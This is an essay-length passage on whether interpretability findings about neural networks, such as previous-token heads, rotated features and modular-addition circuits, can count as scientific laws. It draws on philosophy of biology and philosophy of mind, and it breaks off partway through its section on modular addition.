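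Sober himself says that part of this disagreement is about the word "law", since he and Beatty agree that evolution has no empirical laws. Brandon (1997), in *Does Biology Have Laws?*, prefers to keep the word for empirical truths, because a looser use hides the difference between mathematics and generalisations that depend on how life happened to evolve. For the latter he proposes an intermediate category of contingent regularities, which have some natural necessity and explanatory power, but only within a limited range. One is the genetic code, which nearly all life on Earth shares, presumably because it evolved early and changing it now would be harmful. Biologists therefore call it a "frozen accident". The code explains how cells make proteins, but it would be foolish to assume that any life found on Mars used the same one unless that life shared an ancestor with life on Earth.

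Brandon's category fits regularities that hold only because developers follow the same conventions. Such a regularity could be safe to extend to the next transformer but not to a network that someone designed independently.

Physics has generalisations that depend on history too. Reutlinger (2014), in *Natural Law and Universality in the Philosophy of Biology*, gives the example of the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the entropy of an isolated system never falls. On the usual explanation, this is true only because the universe began in a state of very low entropy, which the fundamental laws of physics did not require. Physicists still use the second law to explain and predict. Reutlinger concludes that dependence on special initial conditions does not prevent a generalisation from functioning as a law.

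Following Kenneth Waters, he also separates generalisations about how a thing is built, such as "all birds have wings", from generalisations about how things change. He thinks the second kind can clearly function as laws, while the first may serve only to classify. "Language models have previous-token heads" seems to be of the first kind. The conditional version describes how training changes a network that starts in a certain way, so it is the better candidate for a law.

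*Laws of biological design* is a direct reply to Beatty that offers a counterexample from virology. *Laws of biological design* (2010) argues that there is a distinctively biological law about the protein shells of spherical viruses. Such a shell consists of 60T subunits, where

T = h² + hk + k²

and h and k are whole numbers. T can be 1, 3, 4 or 7, for example, so a shell can have 60, 180, 240 or 420 subunits, but not 120 or 300. Evolution did not have to produce spherical viruses at all. The claim is that any it does produce will obey the formula, which makes it a statement of the same form as (L).

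The geometry behind the formula assumes a particular arrangement of the subunits, which a virus does not have to use, so it would be incomplete to reply on Beatty's behalf that the formula is only geometry. The shell of polyomavirus has 360 subunits, which would require T to be 6, a value the formula excludes. Polyomavirus is therefore an exception to the empirical claim that viruses satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and not to the theorem itself, which has no exceptions. The same distinction applies to neural networks. Theorists have proved that some networks converge, but whether the networks people use satisfy the assumptions of the proofs is a separate question.

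### Convergence from random features

Simon and colleagues point to several settings in which theorists can explain why separately trained networks represent inputs alike. The simplest is a layer that nobody trains. It has m units, and a program draws the weights of each unit independently from the same distribution. One can measure how similar two inputs x and y look to this layer by multiplying each unit's activation on x by its activation on y and averaging over the units:

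k(x, y) = (1/m) × [a₁(x)a₁(y) + a₂(x)a₂(y) + … + aₘ(x)aₘ(y)]

The function that gives this number for every pair of inputs is called a kernel. Changing the seed changes every unit's weights, which changes the kernel slightly.

How different can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Suppose that a unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise, that the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and that x and y are two directions 60 degrees apart. The probability that a unit outputs 1 for both is (180 − 60)/360, or one third. Each unit therefore adds 1 to the sum with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 2/3, which has a standard deviation of √(1/3 × 2/3), about 0.47. The average of m independent units has a standard deviation of 0.47/√m:

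| Units | Typical deviation from 0.333 | Typical range across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.286 to 0.380 |
| 10,000 | 0.0047 | 0.329 to 0.338 |

With a hundred times as many units in a layer, the kernel varies a tenth as much from seed to seed, so in a very wide layer the seed hardly affects it.

A layer as a whole can be lawful even though its individual units are as random as before. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) explains that in the limit of large width, layers trained from different seeds differ only by a rotation. A rotation changes what every unit does but preserves the distances and angles between the layer's representations of inputs. Comparing two such layers unit by unit could therefore find few good matches, while comparing those distances would show the layers to be almost identical.

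By Beatty's standard, this result is mathematics, since it follows from the law of large numbers. It applies to a network at the start of training because programmers draw the initial weights independently. Training breaks this independence, since the update to each unit depends on the other units. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* proposes a model of trained networks that keeps much of the simplicity of the untrained case. In this model, each layer has random features, and a rotation aligns its input with the activations of the layer before. Experiments must determine whether the model describes a given trained network.

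### Convergence in deep linear networks

Random features do not involve any choice between solutions, which is where functional equivalence would matter. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study a case that does. A deep linear network has several layers but leaves out the nonlinear function f, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The whole network computes

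W_D … W₂W₁x

This kind of network can compute only what a single matrix can, but its training dynamics resemble those of ordinary networks in several ways. Ziyin and Chuang place such a network between two fixed matrices that stand for the rest of a larger system. They then consider two of these networks, possibly with different depths and widths, that receive the same data, except that one network's inputs are a reversible linear transformation of the other's. This is a rough model of photographs and their captions.

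They call two layers perfectly aligned if the similarities between inputs in one layer are a constant multiple of those in the other. Most of the best solutions lack this property. One can insert any invertible matrix T after one layer and T's inverse before the next. The two cancel, so the output and the loss stay the same, but T can stretch the representation between the layers in any direction. A deep linear network therefore has infinitely many equivalent solutions with different internal representations, and on Beatty's reasoning one would expect different runs to reach different solutions.

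They need not, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has a side effect. SGD computes each update from a small random batch of examples. To a first approximation, it minimises the loss plus the step size times the average squared length of the gradient. Among solutions with equally low loss, the added term favours those with small gradients.

For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs w₂w₁x, and the best value for the product w₂w₁ is 6. The squared length of the gradient is then proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 37 for the weights 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and 12 when both weights are √6. The loss is the same in all three cases, but the second term is smallest when the weights are equal. When the weights are matrices, the same effect means that the representation can still be rotated but no longer stretched. Ziyin and Chuang prove that every layer of the first network is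 then perfectly aligned with every layer of the second.

The theorem requires a good deal. The layers must be wide enough, the noise in the training labels must be independent of the inputs, and the networks must actually have reached a minimum of the combined objective. Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break the alignment:

- adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights;
- training with infinitely small steps, which makes the result depend on the starting weights;
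- transforming the labels differently for the two networks;
- stopping at a point that is not a global minimum;
- giving each network some information that the other lacks;
- using steps too large for training to settle in a sharply curved solution.

The first is especially a problem because developers of large language models routinely use weight decay. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which contains the original version of the theorem, also proves that weight decay leads to representations that are not universal.

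Real models are also far from perfect alignment, at about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect, according to Ziyin and Chuang. The theorem also implies that all the layers in a network are alike, which is possible because the middle layers of these linear networks do hardly any useful computation. This cannot be true of a language model in which a later head uses an earlier head's output. The theorem is therefore a weak explanation of the similarity between real models. But it exposes a gap in the argument from functional equivalence. The existence of many equivalent solutions does not show that the outcome is contingent, because training may reach only one kind.

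### Convergence from structure in text

The third derivation starts from the data. Language models tend to represent the months of the year as points around a circle, and historical years as points along a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to how often words occur near each other. They assume that, for words such as the months,

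P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

Here P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together, P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each word on its own, and C is some function of the time between the two months. January and March should then occur together about as often as June and August, after adjusting for how common each word is. Karkada and colleagues found that this holds quite accurately in real text.

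They prove their results for word embedding models, which are simple models that learn a list of numbers for each word purely from such co-occurrences. Earlier work had shown that these models learn the main patterns, or eigenvectors, in the table of co-occurrences. If the table depends only on distances around a cycle, its eigenvectors are waves. A month at position x in the year, where x runs from −1 to 1, then has coordinates proportional to

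a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …

The first two coordinates place the months on a circle. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the time between two months. This makes the slowest waves the largest, so the circle is the most visible part of the pattern. Years do not wrap around, so a similar calculation gives an open curve for them. Karkada and colleagues found that both predictions closely matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

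They then removed all co-occurrences between one month and another from the statistics for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months (excluding "May", which has another meaning) still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round, so the rest of the vocabulary carries enough information to reconstruct the order of the months. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

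This result bears on both senses of contingency. The eigenvectors of a table do not depend on a seed, so within the theory different runs cannot arrive at different geometries. The circle does depend on the data, but it remains even after the removal of the sentences that might seem to produce it. Destroying it would probably require removing seasonal patterns from the whole vocabulary, and text has those patterns because of facts about the Earth and the people on it, not about networks.

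This setting is closer to real models than deep linear networks are, but a gap remains. The proofs cover word embeddings, which give each word one fixed representation, while a language model adjusts its representations to the context. Karkada and colleagues observed that the representation of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. Their theory does not explain this, nor does it cover concepts that form hierarchies. Most importantly, it predicts how a network represents the months but not which heads or units use that representation, so it supports a law about features more than one about circuits.

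### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues regard derivations like these as part of an emerging science they call learning mechanics. As evidence that this science is emerging, they cite five bodies of work: idealised cases that theorists can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of training settings such as the step size, and behaviour that recurs across very different systems. They point out that physics has long relied on the same resources, such as the hydrogen atom and the gas laws.

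One of their empirical laws concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is how much it curves in its most curved direction. When someone trains a typical network on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rises until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays near that value. With a step size of 0.01, it would settle near 200. Theorists can partly explain this. Above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the resulting oscillations move the network back to where the loss is less curved.

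Simon and colleagues describe another example, in which a network of 200 units learns to imitate a "teacher" network of three units. Two versions of the experiment differ only in a factor that multiplies the network's output. With a factor of 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the three directions that the teacher uses. With a factor of 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls. So whether this network learns the teacher's features is contingent on a setting, as Beatty would expect, but theorists know which setting matters and in which direction, which is the kind of knowledge a conditional law is meant to express.

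Sceptics object that people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades, and that the systems that theorists can solve are much simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues reply that the successes worth explaining are fairly recent and that partial theories are already useful. For instance, a theory of how training depends on width lets developers find a good step size on a narrow network and correctly predict that it will work for a much wider one that nobody has trained yet.

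But this prediction is about step sizes, and their case is much stronger for such quantities than for mechanisms. They expect laws mainly for aggregates over many weights or examples, and warn that most such aggregates obey no simple law. They also expect their theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and doubt that learning mechanics alone could settle questions about meaning. As in Beatty's account of biology, there could be excellent laws of learning that permit a particular circuit without requiring it.

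### Replaying the tape

Gould's tape is a thought experiment because nobody can rerun the evolution of life, but researchers can rerun the training of a small network. They can change only the seed, which measures contingency in the stronger sense, or keep the seed and change the data, which measures it in the weaker sense. Biologists can seldom separate the two. The number of runs need not be enormous. If a mechanism forms in all of 60 runs, its probability of forming is very likely above 95%, because a mechanism with a probability of 95% or less would form in all 60 less than 5% of the time.

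Training also involves less chance than evolution. Mutations occur whether or not they are useful, while every update to a network's weights follows the gradient of the loss. One of the two sources of Beatty's stronger contingency is therefore much weaker in training, although the starting weights and the order of the data are still random and equivalent solutions still exist. Simon and colleagues compare the similarities between networks to convergent evolution, in which species facing similar problems arrive at similar solutions. We would expect more convergence in training, because every step is directed at the problem.

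Other differences are less encouraging. Brandon observes that biologists can easily create laboratory conditions that have little to do with nature, which is why they also do laborious field experiments. Physicists worry less about artificial conditions because they are looking for laws that hold everywhere. Interpretability researchers are closer to the biologists here. They can retrain a toy network a thousand times, but even a second run is usually too expensive for the largest models, which are the ones people most want to know about.

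The freedom to choose the starting conditions also has a drawback. Developers change their data, objectives and architectures from one model to the next, whereas the genetic code has hardly changed in billions of years. A conditional law about an abandoned training regime remains true but no longer applies to anything new. Brandon notes that biologists have to measure quantities such as mutation rates again for each population, because these have no universal values. Researchers will likewise have to measure the probabilities in their conditional laws again for each training regime, unless they have a theory of how those probabilities change with the regime. Karkada and colleagues have something close to such a theory for the months of the year, since their formula gives the shape of the representation for any rate at which co-occurrence falls off with time. Nobody has a comparable formula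 for the probability that a language model forms a previous-token head.

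## When two networks count as having the same mechanism

To estimate the probability in a conditional law, researchers must decide whether each network they train has the mechanism, so they need a criterion for when two mechanisms are the same.

Suppose two networks learn to add hours on a 12-hour clock. There are only 144 possible sums, so one network could memorise them all while the other works out each answer. If having the same mechanism just meant giving the same answers, these two networks would have the same mechanism. Universality would then be trivial, because any two networks that master a task give the same answers, whatever happens inside them. At the other extreme, one could require the same weights in the same places. Swapping two attention heads within a layer would then count as changing the mechanism, even though it changes no output, so universality would be false for an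 uninteresting reason.

Between these extremes, each requirement added to the definition of a mechanism lowers the probability that a training regime produces it. If ten language models are trained from different seeds, all ten might have a head that attends to the previous token, six might have it in the third layer, and no two might have similar weights in it. "This regime produces mechanism M" could then be true without exception, true slightly more often than not, or false, depending on what M includes. A claim of universality has no definite meaning until somebody specifies what M includes.

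### Five kinds of correspondence

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who wants to know how a model tracks which adjectives belong to which noun, such as "quick" and "brown" to "fox" in "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". The researcher studies Pythia-14m, an open language model with about 14 million weights and biases, and concludes that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 do this. Since head indices are arbitrary, it is unclear what this finding implies about any other model.

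Neuroscientists have a similar problem, since no two brains are identical. They compare cells across animals by which genes the cells express, how they connect to other cells, how they develop and what they seem to do. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for networks on this pattern:

| Axis | Example of a claim that could hold across networks |
|---|---|
| Functional | Every model has heads that perform function X |
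| Positional | Heads that perform X are halfway up the stack of layers |
| Developmental | Heads that perform X form after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relational | Heads that perform X are in the layer just after heads that perform Y |
| Configurational | The weights of heads that perform X lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

A mechanism can recur on some of these axes and not on others. In Trott's measurements, for instance, previous-token heads are much more consistent across seeds in timing than in position. He considers induction heads especially promising because they recur on four of the five axes. They exist in models of various sizes, form at similar points in training, tend to occupy similar relative depths, and work together with previous-token heads. He knew of no study of induction heads on the fifth axis, the configurational one. The relational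 match is less impressive than the others, though, because an induction circuit includes a previous-token head by definition.

Trott calls function "probably the only strictly necessary axis" for asserting that two circuits implement the same function. The other axes describe further similarities between the circuits, and agreement on them can strengthen the case that a result is robust. A head's attention pattern is evidence of its function but does not establish it, because a head could attend to the previous token without any later component using the information it copies.

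As Trott words it, the claim about necessity is hardly controversial, since circuits that implement the same function have to match in function. It is much less clear whether a shared function is enough for a law. If researchers group attention heads purely by what they do, findings about some of them may not hold for the rest.

### Can a kind with unlike members have laws?

Philosophers of mind use the term multiple realisation for what Beatty called functional equivalence, and they call the different structures that carry out a function its realisers. Hilary Putnam made the idea famous in 1967 by pointing out that an octopus can surely feel pain, although its brain is very different from a mammal's.

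People define "previous-token head" by what the head does, and different models can implement it in different ways. GPT-2 has a learned list of numbers for each of 1,024 positions and adds it to the residual stream, so a head can find the previous token by comparing these lists. The Pythia models have no such lists. Before a Pythia head scores a pair of tokens, it rotates the numbers it is comparing by angles that depend on the tokens' positions, which makes the score sensitive to the distance between them.

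Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that kinds can have their own laws even when their instances are physically very different. His main example was Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event, but one may involve strings of wampum, another dollar bills, and another signing a cheque. A physical description of all possible payments would be a huge list joined by "or". Fodor thought that such a list does not pick out a kind, meaning roughly something that can appear in a law. For example, he accepted as laws that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates and that friction produces heat, but he denied that it is a law that sunlight on green plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat.

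So economics does not reduce to physics, even though physics covers every event in an economy and can explain each case separately. Fodor also used this idea to explain why economic laws have exceptions. A different physical process makes a law hold for each form of money, and some forms may have no such process. Economists could avoid the exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but then they would have no generalisations about money.

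On Fodor's view, there can be laws about previous-token heads even if nobody can say, in terms of weights, what all such heads have in common. On this view, we should expect the laws to have exceptions. For example, some weights might implement a previous-token head that writes the copied information in a form later heads cannot read, so no induction circuit could use it.

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted that mental states have many realisers but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He compared them to jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. If each mineral is green by law, "jade is green" supports counterfactuals, because anything that was jade would be one of the two minerals and therefore green. But if all the millions of green samples on record turned out to be jadeite, they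 would be excellent evidence that jadeite is green and no evidence that nephrite is. "Jade is green" is therefore not projectible, even though every sample is an instance of it.

Kim added that evidence would be far too easy to come by if one could always project predicates that contain an "or". Every green emerald is also an instance of "everything that is an emerald or a flamingo is green". If green emeralds confirmed that generalisation, they would also confirm that flamingos are green, which follows from it. One might object that any kind can be split in this way, for example into African emeralds and all other emeralds. Kim replied that an "or" causes trouble only when the things it joins are unlike in the relevant respects, and emeralds from different continents are alike in those respects.

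He then applied the argument to pain. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. The pains have this effect because of how human brains are wired, so the finding gives no reason to expect the same of Martians with entirely different wiring. Kim also argued that sciences group things by their causal powers, and that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it. He concluded that pains with different realisers belong to different scientific kinds. On his view, there can be separate sciences of human pain and reptile pain, but no unified science of pain, just as there is no science of jade.

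The two types of previous-token head illustrate Kim's worry. GPT-2's heads cannot work beyond the 1,024th token, because the model has no lists for later positions. This is true of GPT-2 models of every size and seed, but it is no evidence that Pythia's heads have the same limit, since Pythia's rotations are defined for any position. On Kim's view, there could be laws about GPT-2's heads and laws about Pythia's, but "previous-token head" would merely be a convenient term.

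How much this matters in practice depends on how many different realisers there are. Kim held that human psychology is possible only because individual humans happen not to differ much in the relevant ways. If they did, each person's psychology would still depend on that person's brain, but looking for general laws might not be worthwhile. Kim's argument likewise allows laws about a training regime if networks trained from different seeds all realise a function in much the same way, but if each network realises it differently, researchers can only study them one at a time.

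Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, thought that Kim exaggerated how much the realisers of a function are likely to differ. Block's Disney Principle is that the laws of nature restrict the ways of making something that fits a given description. Teacups can think and talk in Walt Disney films, but anything that thinks and talks in reality needs more structure than a teacup has. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design also tend to give things with the same function other properties in common. For example, eyes evolved more than once, but every eye has to bring light to a sensitive surface while preserving the information in it, and only some materials are transparent enough for that.

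Other properties depend on the particular realiser. Some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing hand, because the brain areas for the hand and the cheek are adjacent. We shouldn't expect this of a creature with a different brain. Block therefore distinguished "D properties", which come from design, selection or learning within the limits that nature sets, from "realization properties", which are peculiarities of a realiser. Pain can be a good kind for projecting D properties but a poor one for realisation properties, so he concluded that kinds are "relative and graded". He thought that even findings about green jadeite are slight evidence about nephrite, since the two minerals are alike enough that people classed them together.

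Block's distinction seems the most useful of these ideas for networks. The limit of 1,024 positions is a realisation property of GPT-2's heads. But the job itself requires a previous-token head to come in an earlier layer than the induction head that uses its output, so one can project this order to any ordinary transformer with the same circuit. Many cases will be harder to classify. Block warned, following Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, that it is easy to make up a story about why evolution should favour some trait. It is just as easy to make up reasons why training should favour some detail of a circuit, so researchers need to check such details in networks that realise the function differently.

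Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, questioned the assumption that laws cannot contain an "or". The law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100 °C seems equivalent to saying that it boils at 101 °C, at 102 °C and so on. One can reply that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas the realisers of pain work in different ways. Sober granted the difference but did not see why it should stop a generalisation from being a law.

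He also worked out what happens when the law is a matter of probability. If a property P has just two realisers, A₁ and A₂, then

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | P)

where Pr(Q | P) is the probability of Q given P. The probability in the general law is a weighted average over the realisers. In Sober's example, smoking makes lung cancer likely, but cigarettes could contain either of two carcinogens, one of them more dangerous than the other.

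To apply this to networks, let P be having a previous-token head and Q be having an induction head that uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of previous-token heads are of type A₁, and 95% of these feed an induction head. The other 20% are of type A₂, and only 45% of these do. The overall probability of Q given P is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 0.85. If a change in fashion among developers reversed the proportions of the two types, this probability would fall to 0.55, although neither type of head had changed. Sober remarked that a probability of this kind is doubtful as a law if a law has to hold equally at all times.

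Sober did not think that this makes general explanations worse than detailed ones. Biologists find the concept of fitness useful, though what makes an organism fit varies enormously between species. An explanation in terms of fitness is more general, while one in terms of a particular organism's physiology has more depth, and Sober thought that choosing between them is a matter of taste if both are true. This seems right for explanation, but it does not carry over to prediction, because anyone who applies an average to a new group of networks assumes that the mix of realisers has stayed about the same.

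### The same features under a rotation

A criterion of sameness can also specify which differences to ignore. As in a deep linear network, one can rotate a transformer's internal representation (the residual stream) and adjust the weights so that the outputs stay the same, apart from complications in how some models rescale their activations. Two networks could therefore have all the same features but represent each one with a different direction.

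Two dimensions are enough to show this. Suppose that network A represents "plural" by the direction (1, 0) and "past tense" by (0, 1). Network B has the same features, but a rotation of about 53 degrees has moved every point (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y):

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction for "plural" | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Direction for "past tense" | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
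| Activations on "cats" | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Activations on "were" | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |

To get a word's score for a feature, we multiply each of the word's activations by the matching number in the feature's direction and add the results. In network A, "were" has a plural score of 2 and a past-tense score of 1. Using A's directions on network B would give scores of 0.4 and 2.2, so "were" would look strongly past-tense and hardly plural. With B's own directions, the plural score is 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2 and the past-tense score is −0.4 × 0.8 + 2.2 × 0.6 = 1, as in A. Multiplying the two words' activations together in the same way gives 4 in both networks, so the relation between the words is also the same.

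Researchers do not know the rotation in advance, so they run both networks on the same texts and calculate the rotation that brings the two sets of activations closest together, a method called orthogonal Procrustes. Two networks can still fail to match after this fitting, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has only 130,816 adjustable numbers, while there are about 33.6 million activation values for 256 texts of 256 tokens each. Allowing arbitrary transformations would make far more networks match, so a match would mean less.

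*Polymorphism Is Rotation* tested this idea on networks that differ only in their seeds. The smaller networks, two-layer transformers with about 104,000 weights, read strings of brackets and track how many are still open. The larger ones are nine versions of Pythia-70m, whose residual stream is 512 numbers wide.

The experiments use sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a network's activations into a list of active features, and the decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up a direction for each one. The score is the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt version captures. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. The table shows the results when an autoencoder trained on one seed's network processed the activations of another seed's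 network. The ranges cover different places in the residual stream.

| | Bracket networks | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction without rotation | Negative at every internal site | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Reconstruction after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of feature activity without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of feature activity after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

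The rotations looked random. Those between Pythia seeds averaged 31.99 on a standard measure of how far a rotation moves things, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would score about 32. Training seems to favour no particular orientation, much as it favours no particular order for the heads in a layer. Activations also rotate within a single run. An autoencoder for the final checkpoint of one Pythia-70m network scored −0.86 on an early checkpoint, and 0.73 after a rotation. This is one comparison at one layer, but it suggests that a criterion requiring identical directions would imply that a network keeps replacing its features as it trains.

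The recovered reconstruction scores are weaker evidence of shared features than they appear. On the bracket networks, random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, so aligning the main directions of variation may be enough for a high score even if the individual features don't match. Correlations of feature activity are a more direct test of whether they match. These rise a great deal after the rotation but remain below 0.5 in Pythia, so many features have at best a rough counterpart in the other network.

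Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Before any rotation, about 98% of the decoder directions had a close match in the other seed's autoencoder, and in Pythia the best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical direction. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and even the best match among several thousand would usually be below 0.2. A random rotation should have moved the decoder's directions as much as everything else. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* doesn't explain this conflict, so the matching directions are poor evidence for either side.

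Matching features would not guarantee matching circuits. In the bracket networks, the effects of removing each of ten components from one seed's network correlated only moderately with the effects in another, even after alignment (0.52 to 0.69, against a target of 0.99 set in advance). The networks may represent much the same information but divide the computation among their components differently.

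A stronger test would be to add a feature's direction to one network's activations and check that the rotated direction has the same effect in another network. *Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann 2026), a shorter account of the same experiments, predicts that rotation would improve the match. In the experiments, unrotated directions from one Pythia seed had the wrong effects in another, which is consistent with the prediction but does not show that rotating them would help. Nobody has tested the claim on models with 10 billion or more parameters either. There is fairly good evidence that a rotation removes much of the difference between seeds of a small model, but not that their features are then the same.

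### Different circuits for one mechanism

Two circuits can have different connections and still do the same thing, even inside a single network. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which the model has to continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. They divided Pythia's vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and searched for the copying circuit separately in each band.

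Their search algorithm, ACDC, starts with all the connections between a model's components and keeps removing those that have little effect on the output. Bayat Makou and colleagues applied it to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In each model, they ran three searches for each of the four bands and three for a control sample drawn from the whole vocabulary, producing 75 circuits.

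The models seem to copy rare and common tokens by the same mechanism, although the circuits for different bands had different connections and the circuits for rarer tokens were larger. Connections that the search had found in only one band generally improved copying in the other bands too. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also indicated that the activations were interchangeable. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

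The likely explanation is redundancy. Suppose a model has two routes for the same information and either would be enough. Removing one does no harm, so the search removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. With many such choices, slight differences in the input can lead to quite different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the result "phantom specialization".

To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they also trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, copying an answer from the prompt and giving a memorised answer. In six of these models, removing components showed that the two rules depended on different parts. Using the same procedure, they then found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. This makes the negative result for copying more convincing, although the test could have missed differences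 in accuracy smaller than about one to three percentage points. They also did not test for specialisation among features inside a component.

The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide all this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search removed. In the copying experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. Two circuits could therefore both seem complete on this test even if neither works with only its selected connections.

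### Variation in the search and variation in training

Bayat Makou and colleagues did not retrain any of the five Pythia models between searches, so the variation among the copying circuits they found came from the inputs and the search. This variation is not evidence that different training runs produce different mechanisms. But it does affect comparisons between separately trained networks, because the measured difference between two networks includes the variation from searching each one.

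As Bayat Makou and colleagues explain, Méloux and colleagues identified a separate cause of this variation in each of two 2025 papers. In one, they checked every candidate explanation of some toy networks and found that several different circuits could meet the usual standards at once. In the other, they found that a common method of estimating a connection's importance from gradients gives very different scores for different inputs. Averaging over more inputs should make the scores more reliable, but it cannot help researchers choose between circuits that meet the standards equally well. Resolving that ambiguity would take either a stricter standard or a decision to treat the circuits as one mechanism.

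In *Certified Circuits* (2026), "seed" refers to a seed of the discovery procedure, and the network stays the same. Finding the same circuit with every seed shows that the procedure is stable on that network, but not that the circuit would form again in a new training run.

Suppose researchers match the components of two networks by function and find that their circuits share 60% of their connections. The two networks probably differ if repeated searches on one network agree on 95% of connections, but the comparison provides no evidence of a difference if those searches agree on only 60%. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to train the network from several seeds and repeat the search on each copy.

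## Modular addition: one task, many trained networks

Researchers have trained hundreds of networks on modular addition, analysed them and repeatedly disagreed about the mechanisms they learned. We can therefore follow one candidate law, that such networks represent numbers by sine and cosine waves, through several rounds of testing.

The task is to add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after division by p, so 8 + 6 = 2 when p = 12. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input shows that 8 comes after 7, so the network has to learn any order among the symbols from the training examples.

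### Two ways to add on a circle

A network can place the number n on a circle at the angle 360° × kn/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.

The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. 240° + 180° makes 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. A network stores the coordinates of a position (its cosine and sine) and not the angle itself, so it has to use the identities

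cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

These require multiplying a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can do this because a head multiplies its attention scores by the information it moves.

The "pizza" algorithm adds the two positions as vectors. The number 8 is at (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is at (−1, 0), so their sum is (−1.5, −0.87), with length about 1.73 and direction 210°. This direction is halfway between 240° and 180°. Doubling it gives 420°, or 60°, so the answer is again 2. For 1 + 1, the vector sum is at 30°, which also doubles to 60°. The vector sums of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre, and the network has to determine which pair of opposite "slices" a point falls into. It can do this using absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily.

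The pizza algorithm fails when the inputs are opposite each other on the circle. The vectors for 1 and 7 cancel out and leave a point at the centre. The same happens with 2 and 8 and with 3 and 9, so the algorithm can't distinguish the three pairs, although their answers are 8, 10 and 0. Pairs that are nearly opposite leave a very short vector, which makes the answer sensitive to small errors.

If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59 and k = 1, the numbers 0 and 29 are 177° apart, and the sum of their vectors has a length of only 0.05. With k = 2, they are 354° apart, which is the same as 6°, and the length is almost 2. A network that uses the pizza algorithm therefore needs several frequencies, so that pairs with a short sum at one frequency have a longer sum at another.

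### One algorithm with arbitrary choices

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition with p = 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The networks soon memorised the training pairs, but they started to get the test pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. People call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

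In their main network, Nanda and colleagues found waves of a few frequencies throughout. The score that the network gave to each possible answer c was close to a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

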